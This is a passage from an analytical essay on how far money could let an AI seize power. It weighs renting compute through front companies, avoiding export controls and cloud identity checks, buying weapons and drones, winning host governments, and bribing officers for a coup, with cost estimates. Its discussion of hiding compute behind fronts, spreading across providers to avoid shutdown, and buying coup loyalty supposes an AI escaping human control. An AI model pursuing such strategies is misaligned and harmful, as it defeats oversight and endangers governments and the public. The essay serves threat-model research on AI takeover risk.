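10^30 ÷ (3.87 × 10^19) = 2.6 × 10^10 seconds, or about 820 years.

Karnofsky's training figure was deliberately large, and developers may need far less compute. A run of 10^27 operations would take ten months at peak speed, or about two and a half years at a third of that speed. By then the new model would probably be out of date.

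Training a model and running copies of it also need different hardware. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange results, so slow links between them delay the work. Copies doing separate jobs exchange much less data. Each copy of a large model may still need several chips with fast links between them, but these can fit in one server or rack. The AI could rent such racks in ten countries. That is close to the kind of capacity that became cheaper in November, and spreading out would also protect the AI if any one provider switched it off.

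A serious rival to the leading developers would need far more computing power than one final training run uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent most of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments. It also estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers was using in December 2025. The last column here multiplies those estimates by the H100 price of $2.95 an hour.

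| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Cost of renting as many H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | $45 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | $41 billion |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | $31 billion |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | $26 billion |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | $16 billion |

These estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, for example, and long contracts may cost less than the rental price used here. The developers have also grown since then. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before. An AI with $16 billion a year to spend could have matched the smallest of the five in December 2025, but would have fallen behind within months.

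An AI attempting a power grab might not need to match its opponents' computing power. If it has its own model files, it already has a working model and can use all its chips to run it. The danger for the AI is that the people defending against it would have newer and better models, running on many more chips. With a billion dollars a year, it could keep a large workforce of copies running until the other side's technology made them obsolete.

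### How Anthropic got Colossus 1

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Musk's company xAI had built for its own models. Epoch AI estimated its size at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5% of all those sold by the end of 2025. Renting it together with part of the newer Colossus 2 would cost Anthropic up to $15 billion a year. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, had an obvious reason to refuse because it competes directly with Anthropic, but a rich buyer was still able to get this much computing power in one deal.

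Under the expanded arrangement, Anthropic is to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once SpaceX has delivered all the promised capacity, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Google pays SpaceX another $920 million a month under an agreement that runs until June 2029. These deals are strong evidence that very large blocks of chips are for sale.

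But Anthropic also had an established business. Its annualized sales had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and everyone in the industry knew why it wanted the chips. It could sign the contract in its own name and defend it in court. A front company with as much money but no history would be asking Musk to hand a whole data centre to a stranger. He might agree for a high enough price, but no unknown buyer of that size seems to have tried.

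Even Anthropic could lose its access to the chips. After early 2027 the agreement can be ended with 90 days' notice, and Parekh says either side can do this under SpaceX's contracts. Anthropic can find other suppliers in three months. An AI that rented a very large block of chips and ran most of its copies in one building would find that harder, and the building's owner could cut the power much sooner if the police asked.

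### Export rules and identity checks

Until November 2026, American export controls were mostly limited to physical chips. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet did not count as an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent access to them in Malaysia, for example.

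BIS made an interim final rule public on 16 November to close this gap. It took effect three days later, with 60 days for comments. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), those customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

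"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which would rent for around $20 million a year. BIS counts linked data centres together, and the rule also applies if a data centre switches to such a customer later. Data centres that were already serving these customers have 90 days to get a licence.

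An AI looking for computing power could easily stay outside the rule. It has no headquarters, and if its front were an ordinary Ohio company with an American owner, the rule would not apply at any size. A Chinese front might trigger the rule, but the AI could pick a different one. The rule also applies only if the seller knows about the customer. The seller can't ignore obvious warning signs, but a front with honest-looking owners and paperwork might not give any.

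The rule may even help such a front, because keeping Chinese companies out frees capacity for other tenants. SemiAnalysis estimated that the rule left about 300 megawatts in need of new tenants, Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported. OpenAI ran about 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At the same ratio, 300 megawatts would power roughly 270,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing capacity as Colossus 1.

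In January 2025, under President Biden, BIS issued the broader AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS instead added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that people would pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt. Because the controls still target particular countries, a front acting for an AI would need only the right nationality to avoid them.

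The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location. That could reveal a chip smuggled to Shanghai, but it would reveal nothing about someone who rents a chip and uses it over the internet, because the chip stays where its owner put it.

Identity checks on cloud customers address the problem more directly. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report some who trained large AI models. Such a rule could catch an AI that rented servers from abroad under an invented name. But a real person acting as a front for the AI would pass the check, and a front inside the United States wouldn't count as a foreign customer. To find the AI, a cloud company would need to check how the chips were being used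 as well as who was paying for them.

### Total, speed and the size of a single block

Scarcity does little to limit how many chips an AI could get if it only wanted a foothold. A billion dollars rents tens of thousands of chips, a tiny fraction of the stock, and the AI could rent them in small lots from people who don't know about one another. At tens of billions a year, it would be competing with OpenAI and Google for the same supply, most of which is already owned or rented. Even that limit isn't absolute, because the stock roughly triples each year and the AI could sign contracts for chips that don't exist yet.

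Speed is a more serious limit. Paying more can move a buyer up the queue, but it won't get the factories to produce many more chips this year. In 2026 the wait ranged from almost nothing for a small lot of older chips to a few months for 20,000 of the newest, and it could be years for anyone who needed a new data centre. If an AI expected the authorities to find it within six months, a delay like that could effectively cap the number of chips it could use.

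The number of advanced chips a buyer can get in one deal depends mostly on who the buyer is. Anthropic obtained 300,000 H100-equivalents in one agreement, but the seller knew exactly who the customer was. An unknown front company would probably have to settle for far fewer or spend years building a business that others trusted. That would hold back an AI that needed to train a rival to the best models far more than one that only needed to run many copies of itself. An AI that used a developer's own chips without permission would avoid this limit, but it would no longer be relying on money.

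## Weapons that states keep for themselves

A company renting out spare chips mainly cares whether the customer will pay, but a company selling missiles also needs permission from a government, which will ask who plans to fire them. Baldwin counted atomic bombs and nerve gas among the things money cannot buy. A private buyer would also struggle to get much less destructive weapons, and might be unable to use them even after getting them.

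### How governments control the arms trade

Countries that make weapons generally require a licence for each export. Officials usually ask for an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the weapons and promises not to pass them on without permission. The end user of a warship or a fighter jet is almost always a government. Smugglers have forged these certificates, but forgery is much harder to get away with for forty tanks than for a crate of rifles, because a suspicious official can call the ministry that supposedly ordered the tanks.

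The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) sets common standards for these decisions. It covers tanks, other armoured vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and small arms. Governments that join must also control exports of ammunition, and of parts supplied in a form that allows the weapons to be assembled. They must block a sale if it would break a UN arms embargo, or if they know the weapons would be used for genocide or attacks on civilians. Otherwise, they must assess the danger that the weapons would undermine peace or help terrorists or organised criminals, and refuse the sale if they find an "overriding risk". They must also regulate arms brokers and try to stop weapons from reaching anyone other than the approved user.

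The treaty leaves enforcement to each country. Russia has not joined it, and the United States signed but never ratified it, though both license arms exports under their own laws. Each country also decides who may own weapons inside its borders. A front that bought weapons and kept them in the country where they were made would need no export licence, but few countries let private citizens own working missiles.

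Arms makers also have commercial reasons to be careful about whom they supply. Lockheed Martin makes most of its sales to the US government and would risk that business by secretly supplying someone else. It also has little to spare. Horowitz and Kahn report in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* that Lockheed built only about 600 interceptor missiles for the Patriot air defence system in 2025 and hoped to reach 2,000 a year by 2027. Even friendly governments have to wait for these missiles, and the US government strongly influences who gets them first.

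Controls work less well on parts that also have civilian uses. Western sanctions have forced Russia to import electronics through other countries at higher prices, according to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending. Russia has paid those prices and kept its factories running. An AI could presumably buy parts in the same way, but Russia already had the factories and engineers to use them.

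### Owning a weapon and being able to use it

A weapon is of little use without a trained crew, ammunition, spare parts, storage and targeting information. Outside suppliers provide many of these and can cut them off. For example, armed robots in Ukraine often rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by SpaceX. In February 2026 Starlink blocked the Russian military from using its terminals, leaving the Russians with equipment they could not use (Noone 2026, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*). SpaceX also rents out chips, so an AI could depend on one company for both its computers and its weapons.

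Small commercial drones are the easiest for a private buyer to get, because shops sell them to almost anyone. Ukrainian troops used cheap ones for reconnaissance early in the war and soon adapted them to carry explosives, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*. An AI could buy thousands through fronts and might well fly them better than most people.

The AI would still need people to handle the drones. New drones often malfunction, even in an army, and one Ukrainian soldier in Suspilne's *Killzone Donbas* wires and programs his unit's drones before anyone flies them. Someone asked by an unknown employer to fit explosives to a hundred drones would probably guess that the work was illegal. The AI would have to find people who didn't mind, and any of them could tell others about the work.

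### A private company's F-16s

Top Aces, a Canadian company that plays the enemy in air force training, bought 29 used F-16 fighters from Israel for about $100 million, or $3–4 million each, according to MilitaryLeak's *Canada's Top Aces Begins Receiving Surplus Israel Air Force F-16s* (2021). A buyer with $100 billion could pay for a thousand such deals, so the price of the jets would not be an obstacle.

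Getting permission was much harder. The seller, Israel's defence ministry, called the agreement "unprecedented", Janes reported. Top Aces signed it in 2014, but the first four jets did not reach Arizona until January 2021, according to The War Zone's *How the World's First Privately Owned Fleet of F-16 Aggressor Jets Became a Reality*. The US State Department regulates imports of such weapons through a long and complicated process. American aviation regulators then certified the aircraft, making Top Aces the first private company to own and operate fighters of that generation, the company announced (2021). The US Air Force also had to approve them for its training flights, FlightGlobal reported, and such approvals can carry restrictions, according to Shephard Media's *Top Aces aggressor F-16 achieves US Air Force certificate*.

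Top Aces could fly the jets because it hired people the Air Force had already trained. Its first ten F-16 pilots had more than 34,000 flying hours between them, The War Zone reported. The company also relies on over 400 American suppliers that support the F-16. For the most advanced training, the Air Force wants jets with "captive carry" missiles, which stay on the aircraft but let the pilot practise an attack.

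A front for an AI could try to buy Top Aces, which might be easier than repeating the process. It would then own 29 old jets at a known airport. The company's staff of former Air Force officers would surely notice if the new owner asked for live missiles, and officials could ground the fleet by withdrawing their approval.

### Nuclear weapons

Nobody has publicly documented a private purchase of a nuclear weapon. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had hundreds of millions of dollars, tried to get one in Russia in the early 1990s and failed. Libya, an oil-rich state, bought nuclear equipment from a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but had no bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because a successful buyer would have good reason to keep quiet. But a working secret market would probably have left some sign by now.

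Governments own or closely supervise almost all the material usable in a nuclear weapon, and international inspectors check civilian stocks in most countries that don't have the bomb. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have also promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. A corrupt officer might ignore that promise, but he would have to get the weapon past colleagues whose job is to stop him.

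Having a nuclear weapon also doesn't guarantee being able to fire it. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with well over a thousand nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow kept the launch codes. People still disagree about whether Ukraine could eventually have gained control of the warheads, all of which it gave up by 1996. Someone who stole a single warhead would have the same problem, without a country's scientists to help solve it.

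Other weapons that can cause mass casualties might let a small group do terrible damage, but they wouldn't enable it to govern the survivors.

### How far $100 billion would go

Suppose an AI had $100 billion to spend on military power and could buy whatever it wanted. The table compares this sum with SIPRI's figures for military spending in 2025. Canada represents the middle powers, countries with some global influence but far less than the United States or China. SIPRI's figures for Russia and Ukraine are estimates.

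| Spender | Military spending in 2025 | How long $100 billion would last at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| World | $2,887 billion | 13 days |
| United States | $954 billion | 38 days |
| Russia | $190 billion | 6 months |
| Ukraine | $84.1 billion | 14 months |
| Canada | $37.5 billion | 2 years 8 months |

If the AI spent everything in one year, it would be the world's fifth-largest military spender, between Germany and India. If it spread the money over ten years, it could spend about as much each year as Romania spends on its military.

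These comparisons overstate the AI's position, because a military budget mostly maintains and adds to what earlier budgets paid for. American spending in 2025 was 11% higher than in 2016 after inflation, so the 2016 figure was about $860 billion in today's money. Ten years at that level would total $8.6 trillion. Much of this went on wages and fuel, but it also left the military with ships, bases, ammunition stocks and people who know how to use them. The AI would start with none of this. It could hire experienced people, as Top Aces did, but only as many as already exist, and training new ones takes years.

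The AI would face only part of the world's military spending at any one time, because governments direct much of it at each other and some of it would be useless against an AI. For example, the United States allocated $9.9 billion in 2025 to a new class of nuclear-armed submarine, which could do little against a program running on rented servers inside the country. The AI would also save money by doing its own planning and engineering.

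Ukraine's war gives a better idea of what this much money can achieve. Ukraine's military spending of $84 billion was 40% of its economic output, and it had more to fight with than that figure suggests, because SIPRI counts military aid in the donors' budgets. It also had a large army and a population defending its own country, but it still couldn't drive out Russia. An AI with $100 billion and no army would be unlikely to do better against a major power by fighting in the same way.

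### What cheap drones did in the Gulf

An AI might not need to match an army if it could disable one or frighten a government into leaving it alone. Horowitz and Kahn argue that war has entered an age of "precise mass", in which states and non-state groups can use large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. Iran's Shahed-136 drone costs $20,000 to $50,000 and can fly up to 2,000 kilometres. A Patriot missile used to shoot one down costs about $4 million, around a hundred times as much.

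The AI's fortune looks much larger when compared with spending on cheap drones. Horowitz and Kahn write that the United States spends less than 0.5% of its defence budget on such weapons. That would be under $5 billion a year based on SIPRI's total, so an AI with $100 billion could outspend the Pentagon many times over. Just $1 billion would buy 20,000 Shaheds at $50,000 each. But that price assumes a factory that is already running, and Iran and Russia also have armies to launch the drones they make.

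In March 2026, Iran used these weapons on a large scale against the Gulf states, in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes that killed its supreme leader. Between 1 and 8 March, the United Arab Emirates alone detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. Defenders shot down most of the drones. Others hit hotels, airports and data centres, including Amazon's, according to Open Magazine's *AK-47 of the Skies*. Horowitz and Kahn report that one drone attack killed six American service members and that Iran's strikes destroyed US radar systems. The price of oil rose about 38% to around $109 a barrel, according to BISI's *The Shahed model*, though the wider war and the danger to shipping also contributed.

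The drones did a lot of damage for their price, but CSIS found that Iran used them mainly to disrupt infrastructure and make defenders use up expensive missiles, rather than to inflict direct military damage. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly described Iran's retaliation as "hardly a match" for American and Israeli force, but a meaningful way to inflict losses. CSIS attributes the campaign's effectiveness to production capacity, military doctrine and a system for choosing targets, as well as to the drones.

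The war also suggests that cheap weapons may not be a reliable deterrent. Karnofsky suggested that a well-armed AI could make governments hesitate to attack it. But the United States and Israel attacked Iran despite its large and well-known stock of drones and missiles. An AI would also have particular difficulty using threats against data centres as a deterrent, since it needs them to run.

Defenders are getting cheaper too. Ukraine shoots down Shaheds with small interceptor drones that cost $2,000 to $4,000, and Ukrainian officials say that over 60% of them succeed in combat, according to CSIS. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and works 60% of the time, the average cost of stopping one drone is

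$3,000 ÷ 0.6 = $5,000,

which is well below the price of the drone. Ukraine made more than 100,000 interceptors in 2025. The Gulf states had relied mainly on expensive missiles, so an attacker may do best against countries that haven't yet prepared. That advantage would probably shrink after the first attack.

### Whether drones can take and hold territory

To have decisive power, an AI would have to keep control after a victory, which would probably require holding territory or getting the cooperation of people who already hold it. In Ukraine, drones have been extremely good at stopping others from taking ground. Their share of casualties rose from under 10% to 80% in four years, according to Reuters figures in Euromaidan Press' *Tanks hide, evacuations take days, and drones cause 80% of casualties* (2026). In April 2026, Ukraine's defence minister counted 35,203 Russian soldiers killed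 or seriously wounded, while Russia gained 141 square kilometres, The Kyiv Independent reported. That is about 250 casualties per square kilometre, though Ukraine has an incentive to report a high count.

Taking ground has been much harder. Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive in the Donbas in 2026, had retaken 277 square kilometres and 16 villages by mid-October (Terajima, 2026, *Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas*). Retaking one of those villages, which covers 0.17 square kilometres, took more than a month. Soldiers had to cross a minefield and wade through a river while Russian drones hunted them. Robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers still had to ride in and hold the ground (Axe, 2026, *Armored assaults aren't dead*).

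But drones made that advance possible. Zoria (2026) reports in *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* that armoured vehicles reached the Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack, which analysts at the Institute for the Study of War took as a sign that Ukraine had won control of the air at low altitude. So the advance depended on both drones and infantry. If advances generally depend on both, an AI with a million drones and no soldiers would gain much less from the second half-million than from the first.

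Exceptions are becoming more common. Ukraine carried out its first successful assault using only drones in December 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent (2025). The Independent's *How Ukraine 'recaptured occupied territory using only robots'* (2026) reports that in April 2026 President Zelensky highlighted an operation in which robots and drones recaptured territory without infantry. Ukrainian officers say that a single robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days, although people had to service and reload it every 48 hours. A Hoover Institution essay puts the cost of a typical ground robot at about $24,000 and finds that Ukraine increasingly uses armed ones to take and hold ground.

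For now, Ukraine's ground robots mostly do work other than combat. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that they had completed more than 100,000 frontline missions by 20 August 2026, but that combat made up only 2% of their tasks in one leading brigade, and nearly all the rest was carrying supplies and evacuating casualties. In the autumn, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines without soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). Axe thought the defeat wouldn't matter much, because Ukraine was building tens of thousands of ground robots and the next attack might get through.

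Armies still seem to need infantry because of the limits of the machines available in 2026. That need could weaken within a few years, especially if AI systems control the machines directly. But governing a city is very different from clearing a trench. Nobody has yet used robots to run a hostile town, which requires keeping the water running and finding people who are hiding weapons.

### A government as seller or host

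A willing government could solve many of these problems. It could sign a genuine end-user certificate, license an arms factory, lend an airfield and provide trained crews, ammunition and intelligence. It could also host the AI's servers on its territory, so that anyone who bombed them would be attacking a country. This would be the safest version of the headquarters that Karnofsky described.

The government would want a lot in return. Money might be enough to open negotiations, particularly with a poor country. Somalia's military budget was $199 million in 2025, so $100 billion would cover it for about 500 years. A government might value work the AI could do even more, such as breaking into a rival's computers, designing weapons or managing the economy. The government would also be wise to insist on keeping the servers where its own police could switch them off.

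The governments that most need money tend to have the fewest advanced weapons. The United States spends $100 billion on its military every five or six weeks, and it can get powerful AI systems from its own companies. North Korea is the worrying exception, because it is poor and has nuclear weapons. It has also sent shells and troops to help Russia. But it sent the troops a few months after signing a mutual defence treaty with Russia, and it would probably be much more reluctant to part with a nuclear weapon, because it sees its nuclear arsenal as the guarantee of its survival.

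Arms supplies between governments often turn into lasting relationships. Iran began supplying Russia with Shahed drones in 2022, and CSIS reports that Iran may have used a Russian-made version in its own attacks in March 2026, which suggests that Russia had started to help Iran in return. That same month, according to BISI, Ukraine signed ten-year defence agreements with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE to export its interceptors. A buyer of modern weapons needs years of spare parts, training and updates, so good relations with the supplier matter a great deal.

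An AI would depend on its host government even more than most buyers depend on their suppliers. It couldn't sue if the government took its money and seized its servers. Like the medieval merchants who lent to kings, it could pay for an army without commanding it. Its best protection would be to remain useful and keep the government worried about losing its help. The government would have to trust the AI in turn, perhaps with secrets that could bring the government down. This would be much more an alliance than a purchase, and extra money would do little to hold it together if the two sides' interests diverged.

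Such an alliance could still be very dangerous, since the AI might gradually take over more of the host's planning and defence. But other governments would have strong reasons to break it up. They could threaten the host with sanctions or war, or offer it a better deal, and the host might then hand over the servers.

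## Loyalty that must hold in a crisis

The soldiers, officials and technicians who worked for an AI might abandon it for a better offer, just as a host government might. Loyalty here means continued support even when defection would bring a greater reward. Hired labour, by contrast, lasts only while the job compares well with the alternatives. A programmer who leaves for a higher salary hasn't betrayed anyone, and the employer can usually find a replacement within weeks. But if the commander of a guard unit changes sides on the night of a coup, there is no time to find another.

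An AI could run a large business on hired labour alone. A power grab is harder because at some point most of its supporters would probably be better off leaving, for example when prosecutors offer immunity to the first person who talks. The AI would then need supporters who would stay anyway, or a way to make staying the better choice.

### Why contracts cannot secure it

No court will enforce an agreement to overthrow a government, so an officer who took a bribe and then stayed in his barracks would keep the money. If he did his part and the AI refused to pay, he couldn't sue.

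A rival can also make a better offer than the AI without necessarily spending more. A government can offer a pardon, a promotion and the safety of being on the lawful side, which are worth a lot to someone who is already frightened. An officer might even take the AI's money and later accept the government's pardon.

If the AI won, it might have less reason to pay the officers who had helped it. Someone who has helped overthrow one ruler could help overthrow the next, so a new ruler has a motive to get rid of him. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023) notes that dictators purge military elites after coups, and argues that their choice of whom to purge depends on the costs and benefits. An officer who knew this history would discount any promise of a future reward. The AI could ask a third party to hold the money and release it after the coup, but that person would be another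 accomplice who could reveal the plot, and the arrangement would not stop the AI from having the officer killed.

### Singh's account of coups

Military coups are good evidence about loyalty under this kind of pressure, because officers often have to choose a side within hours. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, examines coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. It draws on 300 hours of interviews and a statistical analysis of 471 attempts, according to his page at the U.S. Naval War College. It also includes detailed studies of seven cases in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union.

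Singh called coups coordination games, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejected two older views, which Orbach (2017) describes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. One treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, and the other as an election among officers, who back the side they agree with.

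Most of the Ghanaian officers Naunihal Singh interviewed said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they backed. They backed the side more likely to win, partly to protect themselves and partly because they felt responsible for their soldiers. Singh said in Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) that officers also fear starting a civil war, and that some had joined the side that was starting to win even though they preferred the other.

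Singh analysed this with a standard game called the "battle of the sexes", according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In a simple version, two commanders want to be on the same side, but the first prefers the coup and the second prefers the government. Each cell gives the outcome's value to the first commander, then to the second.

| | Second joins the coup | Second stays loyal |
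|---|---|---|
| First joins the coup | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First stays loyal | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If the second commander thinks there is a chance *a* that the first will join, joining is worth *a* to him and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − *a*). He joins if *a* is more than two-thirds, even though he would rather the government survived. If both join, or both stay loyal, neither gains by switching alone. So the same two commanders, with the same preferences, can produce a successful coup or no coup, depending on what each expects the other to do.

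Plotters therefore try to make victory look certain by seizing the radio station and announcing that almost the whole army has joined them. Singh calls this "making a fact" in *Seizing Power*, according to Sutton (2016). By Singh's account, the senior officials who tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991 had much stronger forces than their opponent Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey them and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

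### Which plotters succeed

Singh divided coup plotters by rank and found that coups were more likely to succeed if their leaders had a higher rank. Those at the top are usually generals, those in the middle are majors and colonels who command the fighting units, and those at the bottom are ordinary soldiers and officers up to captain. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) reports that of the 471 attempts in Singh's data, 238 succeeded and 197 came from the middle or the bottom.

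Albrecht and colleagues compiled newer data and divided the attempts slightly differently. They use "elite officers" for those who already belong to the political elite, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and junta members, and "combat officers" for everyone else.

| Leaders of the coup | Attempts, 1950–2017 | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76.4% |
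| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48% |

Rank doesn't always determine which of the two groups an officer belongs to. Colonel Nasser of Egypt counts as a combat officer in his 1952 coup but as an elite officer in 1954, when he pushed aside General Naguib, because by then he belonged to the ruling junta.

Singh thinks that generals win more often because they can more easily convince others that a coup has already succeeded. Sutton objects that they may just command more force. The difference matters to an AI because it could perhaps supply a group of colonels with more equipment but couldn't so easily give them a general's reputation. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) models influence on the outcome as coming from arms, command and proximity, with numbers alone adding nothing. If so, one chief of staff would be more useful to an AI than thousands of ordinary recruits.

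Capozza also argues that success rates don't measure how weak governments are. Plotters act only when their chances justify the risk of execution, so about half of attempts succeed even when attempts are rare. An AI that approached officers at random would presumably succeed less often.

A successful coup also falls far short of decisive power. Albrecht and colleagues count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for ten days. In Burkina Faso, Lieutenant Colonel Damiba took over in January 2022 and other officers overthrew him eight months later. Singh told Democracy Paradox that coups are most common in poorer countries that have had them before and whose governments are neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian. He thought the chance of one in Canada was vanishingly small. The countries where an AI could most easily pay for a coup would therefore tend to give it little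 power over the rest of the world.

### The price of one supporter

An officer deciding whether to join a coup has to weigh the reward for winning against the cost of losing. Let p be the chance that the coup succeeds, R his reward if it does, and L his loss if it fails. If he cares only about the average outcome, he joins when

pR − (1 − p)L ≥ 0, which means R ≥ L(1 − p) ÷ p.

Suppose failure would cost a recruit the equivalent of $5 million. The table gives the smallest reward that would make joining worthwhile, and how many people an AI with $100 billion could promise it to. It includes the success rates for combat officers and elite officers.

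| Chance of success (p) | Smallest reward | People $100 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $95 million | 1,050 |
| 0.1 | $45 million | 2,200 |
| 0.29 (combat officers) | $12.2 million | 8,200 |
| 0.5 | $5 million | 20,000 |
| 0.764 (elite officers) | $1.5 million | 65,000 |
| 0.9 | $0.56 million | 180,000 |

A very rich AI could afford these sums, even for a plot that would probably fail. It would have more trouble getting people to believe its promises. If an officer thinks the AI would pay him after winning with probability q, it must promise him L(1 − p) ÷ (pq). At p = 0.1, lowering q from 1 to 0.1 raises his price from $45 million to $450 million.

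Paying in advance would avoid this problem. The officer would keep the money whether the coup succeeded or failed, so at p = 0.1 the AI would need to pay him only $4.5 million. But he would also keep the money if he took no part in the coup.

The formula leaves out a lot. Many people would refuse any sum if they expected to be executed, while others would join for nothing because they hated the government. An officer who could get a reward for reporting the plot would want the AI's offer to be worth at least as much on average.

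The price of support can also change very quickly, and it is lowest when the AI needs supporters least. If a rumour cuts p from 0.9 to 0.5, the smallest sufficient reward rises ninefold, from $0.56 million to $5 million. Someone who joined for $1 million that morning would then do better to leave, if he could still change sides without punishment.

### Whether money can change beliefs

Because the price depends heavily on p, an AI might do better to spend its money making the coup look likely to succeed. It could pay a respected general to declare his support publicly, or buy a television station. It could also reduce what officers stand to lose by arranging an escape route and supporting their families abroad. Reducing L from $5 million to $1 million would cut the price by four-fifths at every level of p.

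Secret bribes do less to change beliefs, because a colonel who takes one doesn't know how many of his colleagues have done the same. Good Authority notes that Singh draws on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, which is what everyone knows that everyone else knows. If the AI tells the colonel who else has taken a bribe, he could sell their names to the police. And if everyone learns that the supporters are motivated by money, each will expect the others to leave at the first setback.

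Taking over the broadcasters may not be enough either. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, soldiers occupied the state broadcaster and CNN Turk, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country are unlikely to make victory look certain with a single broadcast. An AI might do better by imitating commanders' voices and talking to thousands of officers at once. But that would depend mostly on its skill at deception, so a poor AI could do it almost as well as a rich one.

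Some of the beliefs that matter in a coup form long before the plot. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both the plotters and their opponents assumed that soldiers wouldn't follow the plotters while he was alive. After he survived their bomb, nobody could believe their claim that the whole army had joined them. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers were starting to think that rebels would win, until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Orbach uses these cases to dispute Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter. In the Strategy Bridge review, Beth Rabinowitz makes a similar objection about Ghana in 1967, where plotters controlled the outgoing messages but loyal mid-level officers arrested them.

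Existing loyalties put a newcomer at a disadvantage even if, as Singh could reply, they are part of what makes one side look likely to win. Officers also have no history of obeying a computer program.

### How rulers keep their supporters

Rulers use money to hold their supporters together, sometimes for decades. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, explains how with selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler needs. A ruler who depends on a few generals and party bosses can reward each of them privately with cash or contracts. A ruler who depends on millions of people can't afford to do that, and does better to provide things that benefit everybody, such as roads.

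Private payments secure loyalty especially well when the coalition is small and the selectorate is large, because a member who defects will probably lose his place. In a coalition of 50 drawn from a selectorate of 5,000, each member might get $1 million a year. If a winning challenger picks his own 50 at random from the selectorate, a defector has a 1% chance of a place, worth $10,000 a year on average. Over ten years he would give up $10 million for an expected $100,000. The challenger would have to pay him $9.9 million in advance to make up the difference.

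An AI could afford to offer that to all 50 for $495 million, but they could take the money and keep supporting the ruler. He is already paying them, and they expect him to continue. An AI would have that advantage only if it already controlled a steady source of income that people expected to last. Selectorate theory therefore gives more reason to think that money can keep a small group in power than that it can bring a new one to power. *Coups* (2025), which extends the theory, finds that coups are more likely when the coalition is near the size at which its members gain least. Paying more supporters might therefore make a coalition less stable, because each would get a smaller share.

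Rulers rarely trust payment alone to secure loyalty. In a 1999 article, James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation described how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria made themselves "coup-proof". They gave the most sensitive posts to people tied to them by family, tribe or sect, built a second army to balance the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched everyone, including one another. Saudi Arabia and Iraq did all this despite having plenty of oil money.

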